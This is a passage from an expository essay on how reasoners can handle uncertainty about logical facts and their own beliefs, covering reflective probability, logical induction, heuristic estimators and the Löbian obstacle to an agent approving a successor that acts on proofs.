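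The logic also lacks "all" and "some". The 2020 version has both, and it is still decidable whether the agent believes a sentence at a given level, but that version has no beliefs about beliefs. Lakemeyer and Levesque leave combining "all" and "some" with beliefs about beliefs for future work. If someone does this, an agent given a finite list of true axioms about whole numbers could reason about the program that computes its beliefs. For each level k, there would then be a true sentence that the agent could believe only at a higher level, as with the agent limited to a million steps.

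## Agents uncertain about logical facts

In the logics of limited belief, an agent at a given level either believes a sentence or doesn't. Mathematicians often have an attitude in between. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than 70 million, which doesn't imply the conjecture. *Logical Induction* remarks that becoming more confident in the conjecture because of results like Zhang's is tempting, but that it is hard to say by how much.

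Probabilities are the obvious way to describe such confidence. The laws of probability, however, leave no room for uncertainty about what logic settles.

### Probability and omniscience

If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, since B is true in every case where A is. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Every theorem follows from every sentence, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that this digit is a 7. An agent that obeys the laws of probability must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. In terms of possible worlds, the agent divides a total probability of 1 among the worlds, and a theorem is true in all of them, so its probability is 1. Assigning a probability of one tenth to each possible digit violates the laws of probability, even though it seems reasonable for an agent that has not done the calculation.

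The usual argument for these rules is that an agent who breaks them can be made to lose money for certain. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent considers fair but that together lose in every possible world. An agent who gives the digit a one-in-ten chance of being a 7 will sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it is. A bookie who has computed that the digit is 7 can buy the ticket, and the agent loses 90 cents. The agent loses in every possible world because the digit is the same in all of them, whereas a bet on a coin that only the bookie has seen would have won in a world where the coin landed the other way. Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookie needs only one logical fact that the agent lacks, so an agent must be logically omniscient to avoid a Dutch book.

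I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950, and philosophers have since tried to relax the rules. Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that we judge a person's probabilities only against what that person actually knows, so that an implication constrains the probabilities only once the person has drawn it. In 1983 Daniel Garber treated "theory T implies E" as an unanalysed sentence that can have any probability. He wanted to explain how general relativity could gain support from an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, and he took the new evidence to be the discovery that the theory implied the oddity. Garber's agent still knows every tautology. In 2004 Haim Gaifman gave probabilities only to a limited set of sentences and required them to be consistent only as far as the agent's limited deductions could show. These proposals permit uncertainty about logic, but they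 do little to determine which probabilities an agent should have before it finds a proof.

### Exact introspection and its replacement

Let Pr(φ) be an agent's probability for a sentence φ, and suppose that these probabilities also obey an exact form of introspection. If Pr(φ) < 1/2, the agent is certain that Pr(φ) < 1/2, and if Pr(φ) ≥ 1/2, it is certain that Pr(φ) ≥ 1/2. Let g be a sentence that the agent knows to be equivalent to "Pr(g) < 1/2".

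- If Pr(g) is below 1/2, the agent is certain that it is. It is therefore certain of g, so Pr(g) is 1.
- If Pr(g) is 1/2 or more, the agent is certain that it is. It is therefore certain that g is false, so Pr(g) is 0.

Both cases are contradictory, just as they were for an agent that either believes a sentence or doesn't.

A possible solution came from a 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied the theory of advanced AI. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) names Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász as the authors of the result and describes it as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. A language rich enough for arithmetic cannot contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain its own probability function, as long as that function obeys only this reflection principle:

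If a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1, for all rational numbers a and b.

Because the principle uses strict inequalities, the agent is certain of every range that has its probability strictly inside it, however narrow, but need not be certain of the exact value. If Pr(g) were 0.49, the agent would be certain that Pr(g) is between 0 and 1/2, and hence certain of g, contradicting the assumed value. If Pr(g) were 0.51, the agent would be certain that g is false, which is also a contradiction. The only value left is 1/2. The agent is then certain that Pr(g) is between 0.499 and 0.501, or in any narrower range around 1/2, but the principle doesn't require it to be certain whether the value is below 1/2. It gives g, the claim that the value is below 1/2, a probability of 1/2.

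*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (Yudkowsky, 2013) works through the same example with a threshold of 30%. The agent then thinks there is a 30% chance that its probability is slightly under 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is slightly over.

The proof that such an agent exists starts with all the coherent assignments of probabilities, meaning those that obey the laws of probability and give every theorem probability 1. Each assignment makes some statements of the form "a < Pr(φ) < b" true, and is paired with all the assignments that are certain of those statements. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that at least one assignment is paired with itself, so it is certain of these truths about its own probabilities. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the proof does not show how to compute such an assignment.

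No program could compute this probability assignment. It gives every theorem of arithmetic probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0, so a program that computed it to one decimal place could always tell a theorem from a refutable sentence. The earlier argument, which used a program that does the opposite of whatever such a test predicts about it, shows that this test can't exist either. The 2013 agent is no longer exact about itself, but it keeps all its knowledge of mathematics and so is still logically omniscient.

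The agent's self-knowledge is also stranger than the example of g suggests. Let h be equivalent to "Pr(h) < 1". If Pr(h) were below 1, the agent would be certain of this and so certain of h, which would make Pr(h) equal to 1. So Pr(h) must be 1, and the agent is certain of h even though h is false. It is therefore certain that Pr(h) is below 1, but by the reflection principle it is also certain that Pr(h) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. It believes that the gap between Pr(h) and 1 is greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n, which is true of no ordinary fraction. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* concludes more generally that a coherent agent of this kind gives probability zero to every set of theories that describe only the ordinary whole numbers.

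The sentence h causes another problem. Let R be "my probabilities are coherent and obey the reflection principle". The argument that Pr(h) is 1 assumes only R, so the agent can follow it and conclude that if R is true, h is false. But the agent is certain of h, so it must give R a probability of zero. The agent therefore obeys the principle while being certain that it either breaks the principle or is incoherent. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a result of this kind.

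### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* takes a different approach, which gives up coherence on any particular day and keeps computability. It describes a reasoner that revises its probabilities every day, and treats them as prices in a market. If Prₙ(φ), the probability of φ on day n, is 0.75, anyone may buy or sell shares in φ on that day for 75 cents. A share pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The market has two other components:

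- A theorem prover slowly produces theorems of some theory, such as Peano arithmetic. By day n it has proved a finite number of them.
- Traders buy and sell shares. A trader is a program that writes down a trading strategy for each day n, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The strategy decides how many shares to buy or sell after seeing that day's prices.

We value a trader's shares, before the prover has settled everything, under every assignment of true or false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses, across all days and all these assignments, never exceed some fixed amount, while its possible gains have no limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits. This is weaker than the Dutch book test because the agent only has to withstand bookies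 with limited computing time, and a bookie who wins just once, by computing a single digit, does not count as exploiting the market.

Suppose the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader bought one share a day. Until the prover reaches this theorem, the shares might turn out to be worthless, so the trader risks 50 cents for each day of waiting. After that, every share brings a certain profit of 50 cents, and the total profit grows without limit. A trader can also profit from shares that never pay out individually. If "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ is provable, a trader can spend $5 on ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. At least one set of ten must be worth $10, so the trader gains at least $5 without knowing which set that is.

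We also need a rule that prevents traders from reacting too sharply to prices. Take a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought one share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold one otherwise would always make money. *Logical Induction* therefore requires each strategy to be continuous, so that a tiny change in price causes only a tiny change in the order. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between.

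With this rule, a program can find suitable prices. The algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders, keeps each within a budget, and combines their orders into those of one large trader. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that prices exist at which this trader can gain nothing. Each day's orders involve only finitely many sentences, so the algorithm can search until it finds prices close enough to these. The 2013 proof also used a fixed-point theorem, but it had to settle the probabilities of all sentences at once.

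### Learning ahead of the proofs

A reasoner can easily compute probabilities that are eventually right about every theorem by giving each sentence probability 0 until a theorem prover proves it, then changing the probability to 1. But this reasoner learns nothing about a sentence before seeing a proof of it, and a trader can exploit it by buying shares in future theorems at a price of zero.

Suppose that a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer as its input grows, and that no single proof covers all inputs. Let φₙ be "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n". φₙ is quick to write down, but the prover can confirm it only by running the program, which may take until long after day n. If φₙ cost less than 90 cents on day n for infinitely many n, a trader could buy one share, wait for the prover to confirm it, make at least 10 cents, and start again, never having more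 than 90 cents at risk. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the price of φₙ on day n must approach $1. This means that the inductor is eventually nearly sure of each φₙ by day n, however long the program takes to run.

*Logical Induction* compares this with the relationship between the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas without proofs, and Hardy could come to trust new ones after verifying enough earlier ones.

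When there is no pattern that an efficient trader can use, the inductor learns frequencies instead. If the digits of pi are unpredictable in this sense, the probability it assigns on day n to "the nth digit of pi is a 7" approaches one tenth. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could profit by selling, since only about one share in ten would pay out.

The inductor's probability for each sentence also converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices obey all the laws of probability, so the reasoner would be logically omniscient if it could finish. On any given day, however, it has assigned probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and some of those probabilities may be inconsistent with each other.

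Even in the limit, a logical inductor isn't certain of every truth, because it gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to sentences that the theory neither proves nor refutes. If a program runs forever and the theory can't prove this, the inductor never becomes certain that the program won't halt. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day n to the program halting within f(n) steps approaches zero. In the earlier example, where Ben watched a program run and could not conclude that it would never halt, a logical inductor would eventually stop expecting the program to halt soon.

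In 1964, Gaifman suggested a stronger demand. If every instance of a general statement is true, the statement's probability should approach 1 as the agent sees more of them. No computable method can meet this demand and also obey the laws of probability in the limit.

### Knowing its own probabilities

Because the theory can describe computations, it can express statements about the inductor's own prices, and traders can bet on them. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be sentences that a program can write down efficiently, and let aₙ and bₙ be lower and upper bounds that a program can also produce efficiently. Choose any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink towards zero. According to the introspection theorem, there are then error terms εₙ, which also shrink towards zero, such that for every n:

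1. If aₙ + δₙ < Prₙ(φₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then Prₙ("aₙ < Prₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ.
2. If Prₙ(φₙ) ≤ aₙ − δₙ or Prₙ(φₙ) ≥ bₙ + δₙ, then Prₙ("aₙ < Prₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

If the inductor's probability is clearly inside a range, the inductor is nearly certain that it is inside, and if the probability is clearly outside, the inductor is nearly certain that it is not inside.

Suppose the range is from 0.05 to 0.15 and the margin δₙ is 1/n. On day 100 the margin is 0.01. If the inductor's probability for φ₁₀₀ is between 0.06 and 0.14, it must be almost sure that this probability is in the range. If its probability is 0.04 or less, or 0.16 or more, it must be almost sure that it isn't. If its probability is 0.055, the theorem implies nothing about day 100. By day 1,000 the margin is only 0.001, so an inductor whose probability for φ₁₀₀₀ is 0.055 must be almost sure that this probability is in the range.

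We choose δₙ, but we cannot choose εₙ. The theorem guarantees only that it eventually becomes small.

The two parts resemble positive and negative introspection, and the same trading strategy explains both. A trader can see today's prices. If the price of φₙ is clearly inside the range but shares in "the price of φₙ is inside the range" are cheap, the trader buys them and waits for the prover to recompute the price. If the price is clearly outside the range and those shares are expensive, the trader sells them. The margin δₙ is necessary because a continuous trader can't switch from buying to selling exactly at the edge of the range.

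The second part of the theorem is possible because computing the price of φₙ on day n always ends, unlike an unlimited search for a proof. The computation of the agent with a million steps also always ended, but that agent had to treat questions about its own beliefs as a special case. A logical inductor instead learns about its prices the same way it learns about any other computation.

### The self-referential sentence

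For each day n, let gₙ be a sentence equivalent to "Prₙ(gₙ) < 1/2", where Prₙ is the agent's probability on day n. An agent with exact introspection cannot consistently assign a probability to gₙ. A logical inductor's probability for gₙ on day n approaches 1/2 as n grows, because a trader could exploit the inductor if it did not.

Suppose that gₙ costs 45 cents or less on infinitely many of these days. Then gₙ is true on those days, because its price is below 50 cents. A trader who buys a share receives $1 once the prover has recomputed the price, for a profit of at least 55 cents. Now suppose that gₙ costs 55 cents or more on infinitely many days. Then gₙ is false on those days, and a trader who sells a share keeps the money. The same reasoning applies at any fixed distance from 50 cents, such as at 49 or 51 cents. Closer to 50 cents, the continuous traders place smaller and smaller orders,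 and the price settles where no efficient trader can tell whether gₙ will be true.

On each day, gₙ is still either true or false, since the price is either below 50 cents or not. In the long run, the proportion of these sentences that are true keeps returning close to one half, so one half is a reasonable probability. With a threshold of 80%, the probability would approach 80%, and the proportion of true sentences would keep returning close to that value.

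*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* imagines a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how probable you consider the claim "you will assign this claim a probability below 80% at 10 o'clock tomorrow". Growing confident either way would make you wrong, because the claim is true exactly when your probability at that time is below 80%. You would end up so close to 80% that you couldn't tell whether the scanner would show a probability below it.

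The inductor therefore knows its probability for gₙ to within a margin, but not which side of 1/2 it falls on. On a late day, it is almost certain that this probability is between 0.49 and 0.51, but it gives a probability of about one half to the claim that it is below 0.5, which is what gₙ means.

### Trusting later probabilities

A reasoner that keeps thinking will also have opinions about what it will conclude later. Let m be a day after n, which we can compute from n reasonably quickly. Write Eₙ for the inductor's average estimate of a quantity on day n, and ≈ for a difference that shrinks to zero as n grows. One theorem is then:

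Prₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Prₘ(φₙ)")

The inductor does not expect its probability for φₙ to rise or fall, because if it expected to become more confident in φₙ, it would already be more confident.

An agent can expect its later probability to equal its present one on average without trusting its later judgment. Suppose an agent gives φ a probability of one half and is sure that by day m it will have worked out whether φ is true. But it also thinks that it will then give φ probability 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. Its expected later probability is one half, the same as its present one, even though it expects to be as wrong as possible.

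The self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly, the probability that the inductor gives φₙ on day n, conditional on its giving φₙ a probability above p on day m, is at least about p. For example, even if the inductor now thinks φₙ is probably false, its probability for φₙ, conditional on its later considering φₙ more than 95% likely, is at least about 95%.

The exact theorem replaces "above p" with a graded condition. Let I be 0 if the later probability is p or less, and 1 if it is at least p + δₙ, and let it rise in a straight line in between. Let T be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

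Eₙ(T × I) ≳ p × Eₙ(I),

where ≳ means that the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero. Dividing both sides by Eₙ(I) gives the rough version, if Eₙ(I) is not too close to zero.

The principle would be wrong with a sharp condition. Let φₙ be equivalent to "on day m, my probability for φₙ will be below 1/2". If the inductor supposes that its later probability will be 1/2 or more, φₙ must be false, so the inductor should now give φₙ a probability close to 0, whereas the principle would require at least 1/2. This supposition includes information that the inductor will not have on day m, namely which side of 1/2 its probability falls on. If it supposes only that its later probability will be extremely close to 1/2, it gives φₙ a probability of about 1/2. So a logical inductor generally trusts its later judgement, but can improve on that judgement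 where it knows that a paradox will affect it.

By Löb's theorem, an agent that relies on proofs can't believe that whatever it proves is true. A logical inductor can trust its own beliefs without conflicting with the theorem because its trust is approximate and concerns degrees of confidence.

### Guarantees without deadlines

All these theorems describe what happens as n grows without limit. *Logical Induction* also proves that we can change an inductor's prices on any finite number of days and still have a logical inductor. So if we replaced its prices for the first billion days with random numbers, every theorem above would still hold. The criterion implies nothing about any particular day, including how well the reasoner knows its own probabilities on that day.

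Early on, say on day 17, the inductor might give ψ a probability of 0.01 and "φ and ψ" a probability of 0.12, because it has not yet learned how "and" applies to these sentences. The probability of φ given ψ is normally the second number divided by the first, which here would be 1,200%. *Logical Induction* defines it to be 100% in such cases.

*Logical Induction* describes the algorithm it constructs as impractical, though the algorithm might do better than the criterion requires. The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, and the paper's bounds on how quickly the properties appear are poor. The algorithm also has no way to choose what to think about, so an agent using it cannot direct its effort to a particular program, even if it must decide by tomorrow whether that program is safe to run.

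The theorems about learning and introspection also concern infinite sequences of similar sentences. They don't guarantee that the probability of a single isolated sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture, will be reasonable by any particular date. This limitation matters less for questions about the agent's own current probabilities, because those questions form long sequences, with one for each day.

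Despite these limits, logical inductors can reason about arithmetic, have opinions about their own opinions, and be right about them when faced with self-referential sentences, up to a margin that shrinks over time. They are also computable, and the earlier impossibility arguments might have suggested that no computable agent could do all of this. However, this result shows only that such self-knowledge is possible in the long run, not that an agent with a fixed amount of time can have it.

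### Estimates that do not predict their own errors

A logical inductor becomes good at estimating by giving more weight to methods that have done well so far. Mathematicians can also estimate a quantity from its structure. For example, let N be one billion. Roughly one in N of the whole numbers near eᴺ is prime, so there should be about 1,000 primes between eᴺ and eᴺ + 1000N. We can be confident in this estimate, although even proving that the number is between 500 and 2,000 may take an infeasible amount of computation.

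In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) consider a hypothetical program that estimates a quantity Y from a set Π of such arguments. They write G(Y | Π) for the estimate. Like a proof checker, the program needs someone else to supply the arguments.

In the main example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101, 102 and so on up to 120. With no information about the digits, the estimator should count each as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, for a total of 90. An argument that the digit for 101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. A second argument, that the digit for 102 is 4, brings it back to 90. After all twenty arguments, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

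Christiano and colleagues propose that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They give this idea two precise forms. The simpler is iterated estimation:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′), whenever Π′ is part of Π

Here the estimator has seen only the arguments in Π′, and estimates what its estimate would be if it considered all of Π. This should equal its present estimate. For example, before it considers the argument about 101, it should expect its estimate to be 90 afterwards, because the digit is as likely to lower the total as to raise it.

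The other form, error orthogonality, concerns other quantities that might reveal an error. Let X be the sixth digit of the square root of 101. Suppose the estimator knew X but ignored it when estimating Y. Its estimate would be 90 whatever X was, so whenever X was 9, we could predict that the estimate was about 4.5 too low. Error orthogonality rules this out. If the estimate of Y uses all the arguments in Π, then its error must not be correlated, in the estimator's own judgement, with any estimate based on some of those arguments:

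G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0, whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are parts of Π

Iterated estimation resembles the theorem that a logical inductor expects no net change in its probabilities, but iterated estimation is exact and must hold for every set of arguments, not only in the limit. It is still weaker than exact introspection because it constrains only the estimator's average estimate of its own output, so an estimator could consider several outputs possible as long as they averaged to the correct value.

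An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by a trick, recognising any question about its own estimate of Y and answering with its current estimate of Y. The agent with a million steps obtained introspection in much this way. Christiano and colleagues do not want the property to come from a special case. They compare such an estimator with a proof checker that automatically accepts any proof of "if I accept this as a proof of x, then x is true". That sentence is provable for each particular x and proof, but the checker should still check the proof it is given. They leave open whether the trick would work for an estimator that must also meet other reasonable conditions, such as never contradicting a proof it has seen.

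A second difficulty is that both properties concern the estimator's estimates of its own output. We can't work out what they require without already having the estimator's code, so they are of little help in designing one.

For these reasons, Christiano and colleagues also try a version that does not mention self-knowledge. They choose a random distribution of problems and require the estimator's errors to average zero over that distribution and be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. Suppose the problems are to compute 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with mean zero. An estimator that always answers 3c₂ has the right average, and its errors are unrelated to its answers. But it fails the test for the predictor c₁, because its error is 2c₁.

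This version has difficulties with harder problems. They prove that computing an accurate linear estimator for the average product of several correlated normal variables is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle. They also find an estimator for the permanent of a matrix, a quantity similar to the determinant but much harder to compute, that is accurate for three natural predictors. But it sometimes gives a negative estimate for a matrix whose entries are all positive, and the permanent of such a matrix is always positive. A more natural estimator avoids this mistake but is not accurate. They conclude that replacing the estimator's own estimates of its errors with an average over problems is unlikely to work, and leave open how to state the original principle in a form that could guide the design of an estimator.

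## Trusting one's own proofs and those of a successor

Suppose a program M1 controls the gates of a dam, and its goal G is to keep the water below the top of the dam. M1 may take an action a, such as changing a gate setting, only after proving "if I take a, then G" in a theory T. T contains Peano arithmetic and facts about the river and how programs run.

The engineers now offer a faster replacement, M2, which uses the same theory and follows the same rule. Handing over to M2 is itself an action, so M1 has to prove "if I hand over to M2, then G". M1 can read M2's program. Supposing that it hands over, it would naturally argue like this:

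1. M2 will take some action b. (Opening every gate provably works, so M2 always has something it may do.)
2. M2 takes b only if T proves "if M2 takes b, then G". (M2's program)
3. So T proves "if M2 takes b, then G".
4. Whatever T proves is true, so if M2 takes b, then G.
5. So G.

A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, so line 4 relies on the soundness of T. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T proves φ. M1 doesn't know which action M2 will choose, so it would have to prove "if M2 takes b, then G" for every b that M2 might choose.

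One such action is shutting every gate during a flood, which would send water over the top. The sentence for that action is true only if M2 won't shut the gates. M2 won't shut them unless T proves the sentence, so M1 could rule the action out by showing that T doesn't prove it. But a consistent theory of this kind can't prove that there is any sentence it doesn't prove.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out this difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They wanted "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve further ones in turn. M1 cannot approve M2 even though both follow exactly the same rule. M2 might also be M1 itself after a small change to its code. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, points out that M1 cannot affirm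 the soundness of even its original reasoning.

### An assistant that only proves theorems

The problem is easier if M2 only proves theorems and M1 does all the acting. Suppose M2 reports that it has proved A, a sentence that would permit M1 to open a gate. M1 can conclude that T proves A, but not that A is true. M1 can still ask M2 for the proof and check every line.

People already use untrusted provers in this way. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) had language models write most of about 159,000 lines in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. They did not have to trust the models' reasoning because Lean's checker verified every proof, although someone still has to check that the definitions mean what they should.

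Sometimes M1 can't check the proof. For example, it might have a short argument that A has a proof, but the proof is too long to write out. Weaver's simplest remedy is to let "T proves A" permit whatever A permits, but Weaver gives two kinds of case in which this is not enough.

In one case, M1 proves "A, or T proves A" without proving either half. For example, A could be "T is consistent". An inconsistent theory proves everything, so T can prove that either it is consistent or it proves its own consistency. If T is sound, it proves neither half separately. It seems A should follow either way, but M1 is not permitted to act on A.

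In the other, M1 proves that T proves A(n) for every number n, but it can't prove "A(n) for every n". Let A(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T". If n does not encode such a proof, T can prove this by a finite check. If n does encode one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). M1 can follow this reasoning, so it knows that T proves every A(n). If M1 could also prove "A(n) for every n", T would prove its own consistency.

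M1 can't ignore the words "T proves" wherever they occur. For example, Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1". Without the references to proof, this becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

### Weaker successors and narrower trust

If a successor that acts uses a weaker theory than M1, M1 can approve it. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic plus the facts about the dam. Let T₁ be T₀ together with "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ, and build T₂ through T₅ in the same way, each from the one before. An agent that uses T₅ can then carry out line 4 for a successor that uses T₄. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and after five generations the agent that uses T₀ can't approve even an exact copy of itself.

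Results on chains of endorsement show that, under certain conditions, a descent in strength from each agent to the next has to end. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of strength. Weaver calls the constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor".

M1 could also limit its trust to M2's proofs of sentences of the form "for every n, this calculation gives the right result". If such a sentence were false, the calculation would go wrong for some n, and T could verify that it did. So a consistent theory never proves a false sentence of this kind, and M1 needs to believe only that M2's theory is consistent, not that it is sound.

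If M1 uses T, it can't prove that T is consistent either, so M2 still needs a weaker theory, though the difference can be smaller. For example, M1 could use T plus "T is consistent" while M2 uses T. The restriction also leaves out sentences that say something will eventually happen, because a consistent theory can prove false sentences of this kind. Adding "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic gives a consistent theory which proves that a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will eventually succeed. This is false, but no finite calculation will refute it.

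### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver proposes to keep one theory and change what M1 proves about it. The theory has a new predicate, □, where □A means that A is assertible, that is, that there is a perfect justification for asserting it. The theory includes the axiom A → □A, which Weaver calls capture, but leaves out the converse, □A → A, called release. Release would guarantee every proof in advance, including proofs that use release.

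Let L be equivalent to ¬□L, "L is not assertible". If L were true, □L would follow by capture and ¬□L by the equivalence, so L is false. Release, □L → L, would then lead to a contradiction, because together with ¬L it implies ¬□L, which is equivalent to L. Without release, the argument stops at ¬L. Weaver's logic also does not include "B or not B" for sentences about assertibility, because assuming that L is either assertible or not would lead to the conclusion that 0 = 1 is assertible.

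A further axiom states that the theory's main axioms are all assertible. The theory can then prove that all its theorems are assertible, because the rules of proof preserve assertibility. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because without release the theory can't go on to prove that it is consistent.

Weaver then gives M1 the "box rule", by which □A permits any action that A permits. If M1 learns that the theory proves A, it can conclude □A and act. The rule also settles the two harder cases:

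- From "A, or the theory proves A", M1 gets "□A or □A", which is just □A.
- If the theory proves A(n) for every n, then every A(n) is assertible, and another of Weaver's axioms gives □("A(n) for every n").

Weaver proves that if the original theory of arithmetic is sound, the new theory never proves a false sentence A of arithmetic, nor □A, nor □□A, and so on. The designers have to assume this soundness themselves, and assuming only consistency is not enough. For example, if we start from Peano arithmetic together with "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", which is consistent but unsound, the new theory proves □(0 = 1).

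Weaver notes that, given any model of the original theory, we can satisfy the new axioms by counting every sentence as assertible. So M1's proof that all its theorems are assertible does not by itself give it any reason to think that they are true. I think M1's trust in its theorems therefore depends mostly on the designers' choice of the box rule.

The box rule doesn't let M1 hand over to a successor that acts. When M1 repeats its original argument in Weaver's theory, line 4 becomes "it is assertible that if M2 takes b, then G", and the conclusion becomes □G instead of G. If M2 must prove that its actions lead to G, M1 has to accept a proof that handing over leads to □G. An agent that builds M1 has to accept □□G.

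For a chain with a last agent, we can count the boxes backwards from the end. For an endless chain, Weaver gives the nth agent a standard with κₙ boxes and adds the axiom κₙ = κₙ₊₁ + 1 for every n. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these axioms, because whole numbers can't decrease forever. But every proof uses only finitely many axioms, and ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite number of these, so the new axioms don't introduce a contradiction. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified very large number, and doubts that the problem as it stands has a standard solution.

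An agent that doesn't insist on proof may avoid the obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but that he did not show that such agents would approve similar successors. The paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. The self-trust of logical inductors is also probabilistic, though it holds only approximately and in the long run.

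### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

M1 acts on every relevant theorem it proves, so it seems strange that it can't accept that all of T's theorems are true. Accepting a theory may seem to commit one already to its soundness, because if the axioms are true and the rules lead only from truths to truths, then every theorem is true. In 1962 Solomon Feferman studied the theories formed by adding a statement of soundness to a theory, then adding one for the enlarged theory, and so on through the ordinals.

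But the argument for soundness needs more than T. It uses a notion of truth for all sentences in T's language, which T can't express, and induction on the length of proofs to conclude that every theorem of T is true. Someone could accept every axiom and make every inference without taking these further steps, just as a reasoner can use modus ponens without believing that it preserves truth.

A person may also have principled reasons to stop at a particular theory. Some mathematicians accept only reasoning that never treats the whole numbers as a completed infinite collection. Logicians often identify such reasoning with a weak theory called primitive recursive arithmetic. If we add a general statement that this theory's theorems are true, we get all of Peano arithmetic. So if accepting a theory meant accepting its soundness, these mathematicians would be committed to Peano arithmetic, which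 they deliberately avoid.

A proof that a system is sound would not necessarily settle whether to trust it. *Montague's Paradox without Necessitation* (2016) points out that any system can be proved sound from inconsistent premises. So such a proof should reassure only those who already trust its premises.

Perhaps the commitment applies to one theorem at a time. Some of Weaver's earlier systems let a reasoner infer A once it has proved □A, but do not let it assume □A → A in advance. That seems to me a reasonable description of what someone commits to by accepting a theory. This rule would let M1 accept M2's results one by one, but not approve all of M2's future actions before M2 has chosen them.

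Even the stronger commitment would not solve M1's problem. Suppose M1 accepts the soundness of T and so moves to a stronger theory, T+. It can now approve a successor that acts only on proofs in T. But if M2 has the same commitment, it will also move to T+ and may act on proofs in that theory. M1 would then need to prove that T+ is sound, which it cannot do in T+. The commitment entitles an agent to strengthen its theory, but no theory it reaches this way can prove its own soundness.

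### Limiting the length of proofs

The theories so far have allowed proofs of any length. Suppose instead that M2 may use only proofs of at most k symbols, and let Provₖ(φ) mean that T has such a proof of φ. For any particular k and φ, T proves Provₖ(φ) → φ. If φ has such a proof, T proves φ. If it doesn't, T can refute Provₖ(φ) by checking every string of up to k symbols. Limiting the length of M2's proofs therefore removes the absolute barrier to trusting them.

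M1 also has limits, and there are far too many strings for it to check, but a cleverer proof may be shorter. Duclaux and colleagues discuss the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". T proves it for each n, and Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of the proof must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n, which could be less than n. No one knows whether about n symbols are enough. An agent with a much higher limit than its successor might therefore be able to approve that successor, but then each successor is again weaker than the last.

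M1 might hope to avoid this cost with one short proof that covers every limit. Andrew Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, from 2019, restricts such proofs. Let φ[k] be a statement about the number k. As Duclaux and colleagues state the theorem:

- Suppose that, for some number k₁, T proves "for every k greater than k₁, Provₖ(φ[k]) → φ[k]".
- Then there is a number k₂ such that, for every k greater than k₂, φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols.

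If φ[k] is 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a consistent T can't prove "for every k greater than k₁, Provₖ(0 = 1) → 0 = 1", although it proves the implication for each k separately.

Critch's theorem rests on four assumptions about T:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k using a number of symbols proportional to the logarithm of k.
- It has a way to abbreviate long expressions.
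- If φ has a proof of ℓ symbols, T can verify this fact with a proof whose length is at most a fixed multiple of ℓ.

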